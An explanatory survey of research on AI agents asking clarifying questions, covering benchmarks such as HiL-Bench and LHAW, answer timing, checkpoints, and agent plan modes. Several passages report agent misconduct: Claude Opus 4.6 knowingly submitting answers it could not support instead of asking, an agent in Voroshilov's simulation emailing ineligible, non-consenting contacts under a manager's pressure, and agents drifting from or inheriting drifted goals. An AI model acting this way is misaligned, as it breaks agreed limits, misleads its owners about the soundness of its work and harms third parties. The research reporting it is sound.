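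The most common fault on that list was bundling several questions into one message. The judge's standard may not suit an owner who is about to leave, because bundling saves time as long as the owner answers every question.

Having the agent plan first made it ask questions more often but did not make it more successful. With GPT-5.2 in TheAgentCompany, an agent that wrote a plan asked questions in 80% of runs, compared with 73% for the simplest set-up. Pu and colleagues think planning reveals more uncertainty. When questions were allowed, the planning agent solved 37% of the tasks and the simplest one solved 40%.

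### Vague words can hide a gap

Pu and colleagues found that vague wording was harder for an agent to handle than missing information, even though a vague phrase at least tells the agent that the owner had something in mind. They compared three ways of altering a request on 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the tasks when they deleted a detail, 27% when they replaced it with a generic phrase, and 19% when they replaced it with vague words. The number of outcome-critical requests rose from 146 with deletion to 173 with vague wording.

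Their explanation is that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to pick a file confidently, whereas a plain omission may make it notice that something is missing. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often the agent failed, not what it noticed. It also used only one model, the one that asked least often in the MCP-Atlas tests.

Another pair of results fits the same explanation. When Pu and colleagues deleted one detail from an MCP-Atlas request, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61% of the tasks without questions and 74% with them. When they deleted two, it solved 39% without questions and 81% with them. Three of the other four models also scored higher with questions when two details were missing than when one was. The two groups contain different tasks, but agents may be more likely to ask when two details are missing because the request looks more incomplete.

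If this is right, the words "the team" in the report request are riskier than they seem. If the owner had written only "prepare the quarterly customer report by morning", the agent would have had no recipient and might well have asked for one. Because "the team" seems to name a recipient, the agent may instead match it to the first mailing list with "team" in its name.

### Telling the agent that the owner is busy

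Agents also have to weigh the value of asking a question against the owner's time. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas by adding one of three notes about the owner to its instructions. In the first, the owner was in a live session, waiting to answer. In the second, the owner was doing other work but was available. In the third, the owner was very busy, and the agent was supposed to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

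| Description of the owner | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |

The gains here are in average partial credit, not in pass@3. Without questions, the agent earned 39.3% of the available credit.

How often the agent asked depended on the request as well as on whether the owner was busy. It asked most often, 0.99 times per run, when the request was outcome-critical and the owner was waiting, and least often, 0.22 times per run, when the request was benign and the owner was busy. So it could tell to some extent which gaps mattered, even though nobody had told it which requests were outcome-critical.

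Each question also raised the score more when the owner was busy, by about 0.13 points compared with 0.10 when the owner was available. But with a busy owner, the agent left out useful questions along with useless ones. The available owner answered 117 more questions, and the agent scored another 7.1 points. Over 300 runs, that is as much credit as about 21 complete tasks. If each question takes the owner 5 minutes, the extra questions take 585 minutes, or roughly 27 minutes for each of those 21 tasks. That is worthwhile for a report that would take 120 minutes to redo, but not for a job the owner could redo in ten.

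An owner who writes "I'm busy, don't bother me with details" may therefore save a few minutes in the evening but lose more time the next day. Adding one note cut questions by a third, from 186 to 124, though the test covered only one model on one set of tasks, and the owner was only described as busy.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Many of LHAW's gaps are visible in the request itself. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which an agent finds most of the gaps only after it has started. Half of its 300 tasks are program repairs, again from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions that the agent has to turn into database queries.

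The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, called blockers, or about 3.8 per task. A blocker can be a missing fact, an ambiguous request, or a contradiction. For example, one database question asks for schools that are "overcrowded", but neither the question nor the database defines the word. An agent can't know that the definition is missing from the database until it opens it.

The public leaderboard page for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* lists seven conditions for a blocker. It must be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact answer. The agent must be unable to guess that answer or find it in the files. Solving one blocker must not give away another, nothing available to the agent may leak the answer, and the blocker must fit the task rather than bring in an odd new requirement.

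To check the tasks, the researchers required that agents fail at least 95% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and that at least one model succeed 85% of the time when given all the answers at the start. A language model responds to the agent's questions. It gives the answer to a blocker only if a question directly targets that blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

In these tasks, an agent has to look around to notice a gap as well as to close it. Elfeki and colleagues designed the blockers to emerge as the agent explores the code, inspects the database or tries to run something. This is awkward for an agent that has to ask its questions at 6:01 p.m., before it has opened a file. It would be better off spending the first few minutes on last quarter's report and the customer database, if the owner can stay that long.

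### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything. To prevent this, Elfeki and colleagues score questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

*P* is precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker. *R* is recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Their harmonic mean, a kind of average, is low if either number is low.

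Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks nothing scores zero. An agent that asks five questions and hits three different blockers has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%. One that asks fifty questions and hits all four has perfect recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

Ask-F1 weights a missed blocker and a needless question roughly equally, though they are rarely equally bad for an owner. In the earlier example with the quarterly report, skipping a necessary question lost 31 minutes on average, and asking an unnecessary one lost 1.4. The measure also doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as using the wrong quarter, from minor ones, such as using the wrong typeface. That matters less here because every blocker in the benchmark is serious enough to spoil the result.

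### From nearly 90% to under 40%

The *HiL-Bench* paper compares pass@3 when models have all the information at the start with pass@3 when they must decide for themselves what to ask:

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, own questions | Ask-F1 | Program repairs, full information | Program repairs, own questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
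| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

The text of the same paper gives the best scores as 38% on database tasks and 12% on repairs, and Elfeki and colleagues repeat those numbers in their summary. The table is probably right, because its two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 average 24.3%, the score Scale AI gives that model on the leaderboard.

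By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard with 27.7%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so it may not be any better than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 has reached 29%. Surprisingly, it solved 32% of the program repairs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 asked questions about 53% of the blockers, and 53% of its questions were about a blocker.

The collapse happens partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, and a database task has about four. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers in these tasks. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would find all four in only 14% of runs. Its chance of finding all four in at least one of three runs would be 36%, which is close to its actual score of 39%. So an agent can notice most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. It would do better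 on a real request with a single serious gap.

The models also failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. It asked about only 14% of the blockers, though 55% of its questions addressed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the blockers, but only 36% of its questions addressed one, because many were too broad.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found this in 45% of the failures in which it had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In those database runs, the agent had no way to ask questions, so it could do little except submit something or give up. When it had a tool for asking, the share was still 40%, which is more worrying because the agent could have asked and didn't. Each figure is based on only twenty failures.

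All four models found less than 40% of the blockers in program repairs. Scale AI explains this by saying that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual choice without noticing the gap. They are more careful with a database that has a company's own rules because it looks unfamiliar. Agents could make the same mistake with an ordinary office report. An agent that has seen thousands of quarterly reports may apply the usual meaning of "quarterly" when the company uses the word differently.

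### Training an agent to ask

Elfeki and colleagues argue that agents are bad at asking questions because nobody has trained them to do it well. Usual training rewards a finished task or an answer that people like, so a model that guesses right without asking gets no less reward. To test this, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards, to train Qwen3 32B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones.

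The model gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a solved one. At the end of the task, it also gains the fraction of blockers it found. If there are four blockers, a model that asks three useful questions and two useless ones scores 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. A model that finds all four by asking fifty questions scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4, and a model that asks no questions scores 0.

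In a task with four blockers, a hit is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a miss loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. That threshold may be too low for an owner whose evening would be interrupted by questions, and too high for an unattended run in which a mistake wastes the whole night. Developers could change the threshold by changing the penalty for a miss.

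The *HiL-Bench* paper reports results on 30 tasks of each type that the model had not seen, after training on 120 others:

| Measure | Before training | After training on the other type | After training on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, program repairs | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Pass@3, database tasks | 11% | not given | 24% |
| Pass@3, program repairs | 1% | not given | 7% |

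Both precision and recall improved, so the model did not simply learn to ask more questions. It completed only about four more of the 30 database tasks and two more of the 30 repairs, and with so few tasks the exact percentages mean little.

In the middle column, a model that had practised only on database questions got better at asking about program repairs, and the other way round. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. Part of the improvement may instead come from learning what sort of question the judge accepts, because both types of task use the same asking tool, the same kind of planted blocker and the same judge. A test with human owners and gaps that nobody planted would help to distinguish between these explanations.

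### Simulated owners and real ones

In both benchmarks, the owner is a language model that always replies at once and has the right answer for every gap that matters. A real owner may reply "the usual customers", may misremember the rule, or may never have decided how much a customer must spend to count. Even a perfect question wouldn't close the gap then, so agents that can ask questions probably score higher in these benchmarks than they would in an office.

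The agents were also given strong hints that they might need to ask. Pu and colleagues told their agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. Scale AI told its agents that a knowledgeable colleague was available and that they should ask when they couldn't resolve something. Agents without such instructions would probably ask less, but an owner can write a similar hint in a few seconds, such as "this request may be missing something important, so ask me before I leave at 6:15."

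Researchers also made the gaps in the benchmarks on purpose, whereas owners tend to leave out what they think is obvious. Some of that is obvious to an agent with access to the files. The benchmarks can therefore show that an agent overlooks gaps, but not how many serious gaps an ordinary request contains.

Developers have since replaced the models in both benchmarks with newer ones, so the individual scores may be out of date. GPT-5.5's result on program repairs suggests that this ability can improve quickly between versions. The differences between models are a better guide to practice than any single score. Models that did equally well on complete requests differed widely in how often they asked questions, so an owner who switches agents can't assume the new one will ask as readily.

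An agent's silence also doesn't mean that the request was clear. Every database task in HiL-Bench had several serious gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one in seven of those gaps. An agent with no questions can still write down what it is about to do. If it writes "I'll cover July to September", the owner may spot an assumption the agent hadn't noticed.

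## When in the work to ask, and when to ask again

If the agent asks before it has read any files, it may miss some of the gaps in its instructions, but if it reads first, the owner may have left by the time it asks. The best time to ask depends partly on how quickly an answer becomes less useful as the work goes on.

### How fast an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues measured this by giving agents the missing fact at fixed points, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. They used 84 of the incomplete requests from LHAW (36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro). Agents attempted each request three times under each of seven conditions. Agents had the complete request in one condition and never got the missing fact in another. In the other five, a message from the user supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work, in words such as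 "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The researchers measured the work in actions, based on how many the same model needed with the complete request. They tested four models, one of them only on MCP-Atlas, for 6,048 runs in all.

Their reasoning starts from an upper bound on the value of a late answer:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of the answer at point *t*, VOI(0) is its value at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work the agent has committed by then. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Once the agent has committed a quarter of the work, the same answer can raise it by at most 30. Gulati and colleagues expected *C* to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because early choices shape everything after them. They expected it to rise more steadily when an input is missing, such as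 which database to use, because only some steps depend on the input and the agent may find it by looking around.

The table gives pass@3 for the two benchmarks where the answers made a clear difference.

| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
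| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that got an early answer about the goal did almost as well as agents given a complete request, but by 70% of the way through the work, an answer no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, and the agents assumed JSON instead of CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the job in the wrong format. Early answers about inputs helped less than early answers about the goal, but their benefit declined more gradually.

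The samples are small. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from 18 combinations of a model and a task, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 successes instead of 14. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the work" means after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. In TheAgentCompany, the agents mostly failed even with a complete request, and the timing of answers about the goal made no clear difference.

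Gulati and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro, answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task beat no answer for all four kinds of missing information. A missing constraint supplied at 90%, for example, gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal did about as well as none. The clearest loss there, for missing inputs supplied at 90%, was roughly two successes out of 28. The SWE-Bench Pro results may overstate the benefit of late answers, however, because some of its repairs take a single action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment in those tasks.

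A late answer can still do harm. One agent learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and it made rounding and formatting errors while converting the tables it had already produced.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that these timing effects depend mostly on the task, not the model, because the models' results on TheAgentCompany correlated strongly. But the results they correlated were success rates, and the same tasks can be hard for two models even if an answer helps each model at a different point in the work.

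### What counts as committed

The bound explains the results of Gulati and colleagues, but they never measured *C*, so their results don't test it. They define *C* as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. By that definition, if an agent's first action depended on the goal, *C* would be 1 after that action and the answer would already be worthless. Their figure of 0.78 rules that out. The bound works better if *C* is the share of the whole job that the agent can no longer change.

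For an overnight report, that share may stay low for hours. If the agent learns at 9 p.m. that the owner meant the fiscal quarter, it can rerun the queries with new dates and rewrite the summary before morning. The answer would still save most of the 36 minutes it was worth at 6 p.m. It loses much of that value once the agent has emailed the report. An agent can therefore keep an answer useful for longer by leaving irreversible steps until the end.

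### When models ask without prompting

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any point. They used seven tasks from TheAgentCompany and warned the models in the instructions that critical information might be missing.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the work | 3% |
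| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the work | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none asked | not given |

GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" But if an agent works steadily from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. and first asks a question 43% of the way through, the owner won't get that question until about 9:30 p.m.

Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions came too late to make up for a missing goal. They base this on curves, but the clearest evidence in those curves comes from MCP-Atlas, and the models asked these questions in TheAgentCompany. In TheAgentCompany, pass@3 was 0.11 when the models got an answer about the goal 10% of the way through the work, and 0.12 when they got no answer. An owner who is about to leave would need the questions sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that asking earlier would have helped the models complete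 these particular tasks.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of ordinary programming work from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification in these sessions either, although the longest 0.1% of their turns lasted almost an hour or more. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns.

### Reading first, then asking

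The results for missing goals favour asking at once, but many of the gaps in HiL-Bench become apparent only after the agent has explored the files. An agent could try to account for both findings by first reading without changing anything, then asking about the goal, and only then starting work that would be hard to redo.

The figures on wasted work give this order some support. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the answer arrived but didn't take it when it had the complete request. In TheAgentCompany, none of the actions in the first 10% of the work were wasted, because an agent opens the browser and finds the right page whatever the goal is. The share rose to 9.6% at the 30% point and 21.7% at the 90% point. Some of the actions counted as wasted were still useful. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, agents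 listed the tables and examined the columns until they found the right one.

On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions agents took before even the earliest answer were wasted. The value of an answer about the goal also fell sharply between the 10% and 30% points, which are at most a few actions apart in such short tasks. Some of those actions probably only looked things up. If so, an agent can settle on the wrong approach while it is still reading, before it has changed anything. The experiment can't confirm this, because the answers arrived at fixed points whether the agent was reading or building.

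Claude Code's plan mode and the SWE-Clar benchmark already make agents read before they build, but neither compares this with asking immediately. The nearest test is of Pu and colleagues' planning agent, which asked more often than the simplest set-up and solved slightly fewer tasks.

The owner's plans for the evening also matter. Suppose that at 6:01 the agent has its doubt about the quarter, which is worth 36 minutes, and that ten minutes of reading will reveal an equally serious doubt, such as an undefined minimum spend. As before, a message takes the owner 5 minutes, and a second question in the same message adds 1 minute.

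| Chance that the owner is still there after ten minutes | Ask now, then again if possible (minutes saved) | Read first, then ask both (minutes saved) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| 50% | 46.5 | 33 |

Asking once is better only if the owner is at least 89% likely to stay. Otherwise the agent should ask the obvious question immediately and risk a second interruption. It could also ask at 6:01 how long the owner will be around, which the owner can answer in seconds, so the agent wouldn't have to guess.

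### Checking again during the run

Owners who stay available can also check the work as it proceeds. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. People usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to diagnose the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked having to leave all this until the end.

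The researchers turned this cycle into a model that chooses when an agent should stop for a check. Each step has some probability of being correct, and after one wrong step all later ones count as wrong. If the user last approved step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *K* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

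- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step *j*.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*, with the best choice of later checkpoints.
- *m* is the first wrong step, and the sum runs over every step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *D* is the time to inspect each step up to *m*, *K* is the time to explain the correction, and *R* is the agent's time to redo steps *m* to *j*.

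A program starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every earlier step. For example, a task might have two steps left, with confirming taking 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing a step 10 seconds, leaving out the time to explain a correction. If each step is 91% likely to be right, checking and repair take an expected 16 seconds with a single check at the end and 25 seconds with a check after each step. At 50%, checking after each step is slightly quicker, at an expected 66 seconds compared with 67.5.

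In the model, the agent stops after nearly every step of a 16-step task when steps are at most 70% reliable, and only at the end when they are 99% reliable. The model also has more checkpoints around steps where mistakes are likely.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The researchers planted an error in each of these trials, and added one trial without an error so that people wouldn't always expect one.

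Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% longer when it was near the end.

The planted errors were mistakes in execution, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. The model defines the starting point as correct, so it never schedules a check of the goal before the first step. A misread goal is like an error made before that step, and the large saving for early errors suggests that catching it would be worthwhile, but the study didn't measure this. Zhou and colleagues recommend that agents present a plan for review before they begin.

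The participants were also sitting in front of the agent with nothing else to do. In an unattended run, a question the agent asks at 9 p.m. may not be answered until 8 a.m. With a confirmation time of eleven hours instead of 10 seconds, the model would almost certainly place every check at the end. The exchange before the owner leaves therefore matters more, since it may be the only one.

### When the owner changes their mind

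Owners can change their minds after confirming a goal. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify the user's behaviour in each session. It labelled the user a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. Each session got only one label, so smaller changes of mind probably went uncounted.

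Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents handle such changes. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. The agent starts on an altered request, and 60% of the way through a message adds a missing detail, corrects an error or removes an unneeded condition. These are the shares of tasks that ended with the result the user finally wanted, first without the message and then with it:

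| Change during the task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail added | 13% → 55% | 13% → 44% | 8% → 22% |
| Error corrected | 2% → 54% | 4% → 41% | 2% → 18% |
| Condition removed | 30% → 52% | 26% → 39% | 13% → 19% |

The messages helped, and most recoveries came within about ten actions. But Zou and colleagues don't report how the agents did when they had the right request from the start, so the remaining failures may be due as much to hard tasks as to the change of mind.

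When the goal changes, the agent has to find everything it made under the old one. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In the customer report, the same mistake would leave "May to July" in the title above figures for July to September.

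The timing results differ from those of Gulati and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and in 57% when it came at 80%. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models did worse with late messages, but the evidence is unreliable. In their table, the DeepSeek results for three of the four positions are identical to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 on every website. Mistral's results for the last position are also identical to Qwen's.

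An owner who remembers something at 10 p.m. should still tell the agent, because a capable agent may be able to use the information even late in the job. The agent has to check for messages during the night, especially before it sends anything.

### When an assumption fails or the scope has to grow

New facts can make a question worth asking even when the owner hasn't changed their mind. Suppose the agent didn't ask which quarters to use because the last six reports used calendar quarters, which left a 3% chance of error. At 8 p.m. it finds a memo about moving all reporting to the fiscal year. If the chance of error is now 20%, asking would save an average of 24 minutes instead of 3.6, which justifies a 5-minute question. Learning that the customer database had moved would not justify reopening the goal, because the agent could use the new location and still deliver what the owner agreed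 to.

An agent also needs a new agreement if it can reach the target only by going beyond the limits it was given. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be existing clients classified as professional investors who had consented to marketing. During the run, a manager sent six messages pushing for a larger number, such as "I need a serious number by end of day," but none gave permission to contact anyone else.

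The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the three conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they described its job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. In one of those 13 runs, it contacted 220 people. Voroshilov's abstract reports 2 of 15 for the stated conditions, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages from the manager. The study has one author and relies mainly on one model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

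Under the vague instructions, the agent had no agreed limits to abandon. The four breaches under the clear instructions are closer to a change of scope without permission. The agent should instead report that only 14 people qualify and say which condition prevents more from qualifying. Voroshilov's manager answered every clarifying question evasively, so the agent could not have obtained a new agreement. Even with the manager's approval, marketing to people who had not consented would still have been unlawful.

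In all 15 runs with clear instructions, the agent also searched for contacts who failed at least one condition. Voroshilov counts this as drift. Some of the searching may be reasonable, since an agent has to know how many people a condition excludes before it can tell the owner how that condition affects the task. But the agent needs the owner's agreement again before it emails those people.

### When the agent drifts from the goal

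An agent sometimes gradually starts to pursue something else even though neither the owner nor the facts have changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund. For example, they told an agent to maximise profits, then showed it news stories and emails that favoured cutting emissions but didn't tell it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall, under this kind of pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal. If it invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

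All four tested models drifted to some degree. With a plain statement of the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic statement, which told the agent to ignore emissions completely, lowered the scores significantly for every model.

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment over 30 simulated quarters in *Inherited Goal Drift*, only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted beyond minor fluctuations. However, when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that picks up another agent's unfinished work overnight should therefore start from the owner's goal and not infer it from what the previous agent did.

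Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through by editing the agent's standing instructions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. In another test, the instructions specified in advance when agents should change from cutting emissions to making profits. Several agents then invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had bought for the earlier goal, a failure similar to the one involving the old starting point in the map search.

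An agent can also lose part of the goal without any pressure. A long run may exceed the amount of text a model can work with at once, and the software then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that on one programming benchmark, the first summary left out about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries lost more. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do roughly six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

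So by 2 a.m. an agent may still remember to produce a customer report but have forgotten "don't send it outside the company". The owner settled that question at 6 p.m. and doesn't need to answer it again. The agent should keep the exact words of the agreement in a file separate from its summaries, and reread them before it sends the email.

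## How to state a goal so that it can be checked

Keeping the exact words of the agreement helps only if the owner could have spotted a mistake in them. The agent could write, "I'll prepare the quarterly customer report and get it to the team by morning." The owner would accept this because it repeats their request, even if the agent had the wrong quarter, customers and team in mind.

Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent may misunderstand the goal a user states, so users also need a way to check what it has understood. They draw on research into conversation, where one person presents something and the other shows that they accept it. The owner's "yes" therefore confirms a detail, such as which months are meant, only if the agent's message included it. An agent can test a draft message by writing the one it would send if it had understood the goal differently. If the two are identical,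 the owner can't spot the misunderstanding from the message.

The agent can present the goal in several forms, and each makes some mistakes easy to see and others hard.

| Form | In the report example | A mistake it exposes | A mistake it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the outcome | "Two pages for account managers on what customers paid from 1 July to 30 September" | The wrong months or the wrong reader | Anything the sentence leaves out, such as a minimum spend |
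| Choice between readings | "July to September, or May to July?" | The wrong quarter | A reading that isn't on the list, such as the last ninety days |
| Plan | "Query the billing database, total the revenue by customer, write a summary, email it" | The wrong database, or an email the owner didn't want to send | The wrong quarter or the wrong reader |
| Sample of the result | A first page with a title, a chart and three customers | The wrong quarter or format | Mistakes on later pages or in the recipient list |
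| Finish test | "Every total matches the billing database" | A standard the owner doesn't share | Anything the test doesn't measure |

### Restatements and choices

When the agent restates the goal, the owner may catch an assumption that the agent hasn't noticed. But the owner has to spot the mistake without help, and a busy person can easily miss a wrong date. Asking the owner to choose between two quarters shows them what the agent is unsure about and requires an answer, but the agent can ask this only if it has thought of both readings.

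Claude Code has a tool for such choices. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, one call to the tool can contain up to four questions, each with two to four options. That is enough to ask about the quarter, the customers, the team and the format in a single message. An owner who wanted the last ninety days would need an "Other" option for typed answers, which applications can add. Developers can also turn on previews, which let the owner choose between mock-ups of a layout or colour scheme instead of descriptions.

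Before Anthropic built its tool for asking users questions, it tried to get Claude to write the questions as a formatted list in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* reports that Claude usually managed this but sometimes added extra sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. With the separate tool, Claude offered several options more reliably. The tool also stops the agent's work until the user answers, which is a problem if the user has gone home.

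Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar tool that allows fewer questions. Rao's *Feat*, a note on a change to Codex's code, describes a tool that takes one to three questions, with instructions for the model to prefer one unless several independent decisions are holding up the work. That suits a user who is staying at the keyboard. An owner who is about to leave would do better to get all the important questions at once, since in the earlier example a second question adds only 1 minute to a 5-minute interruption.

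Some owners can't answer specific questions yet because they have only a rough idea of what they want. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests that they ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions before it writes any code. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for a new software project than for a quarterly report.

### Plans

A plan shows the owner how the agent will do the work. In Claude Code's plan mode, users who find a mistake can send the plan back with instructions or correct it themselves in a text editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Codex's Plan mode gathers context and asks questions before it proposes anything. When Google's Deep Research agent launched in 2024, users could revise or approve its research plan before it searched the web and wrote a report.

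xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear or a change would have a large effect, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. This safeguard works only if the agent notices the ambiguity, and the HiL-Bench results suggest that agents often don't. "Prepare the quarterly customer report" may look like a routine job that needs no plan.

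A plan can also be sound and still serve the wrong reader. Suppose the agent thinks the report is for the board, but the owner wants it for account managers. The board needs total revenue and a trend, while account managers need a list of customers whose spending has fallen. The plan "Query the billing database, total the revenue by customer, write a summary, email it" fits both reports, so an owner who checks whether each step makes sense will find nothing wrong.

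An owner can check a goal more easily when the plan states the outcome before the steps. OpenAI's instructions for Codex in Plan mode, called the *plan prompt*, call for detail about intent as well as implementation. If a plan begins with "for account managers, covering 1 July to 30 September", the owner can correct the intended readers or the dates without having to judge the database query. The owner may never reach those words if they are in step 14.

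Two research systems let people write the plan together with the agent. One of them, *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), puts the plan in a shared document, where a researcher and an agent can edit the steps and divide them between themselves. In a laboratory study, sixteen researchers found it easier to steer than a chat-based agent and no harder to use. That result is about control over the work, which people can have even when the plan has the wrong purpose.

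*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, lets users edit an agent's plan before it starts browsing the web and step in later. In a test on general research questions, the agent's success rate rose from about 30% to about 52% when it could get help from a simulated user who had extra information about the task. Because the simulated user provided knowledge the agent lacked, the result doesn't show how much the shared plan helped. The test also doesn't show whether people find mistakes in a plan when they review it.

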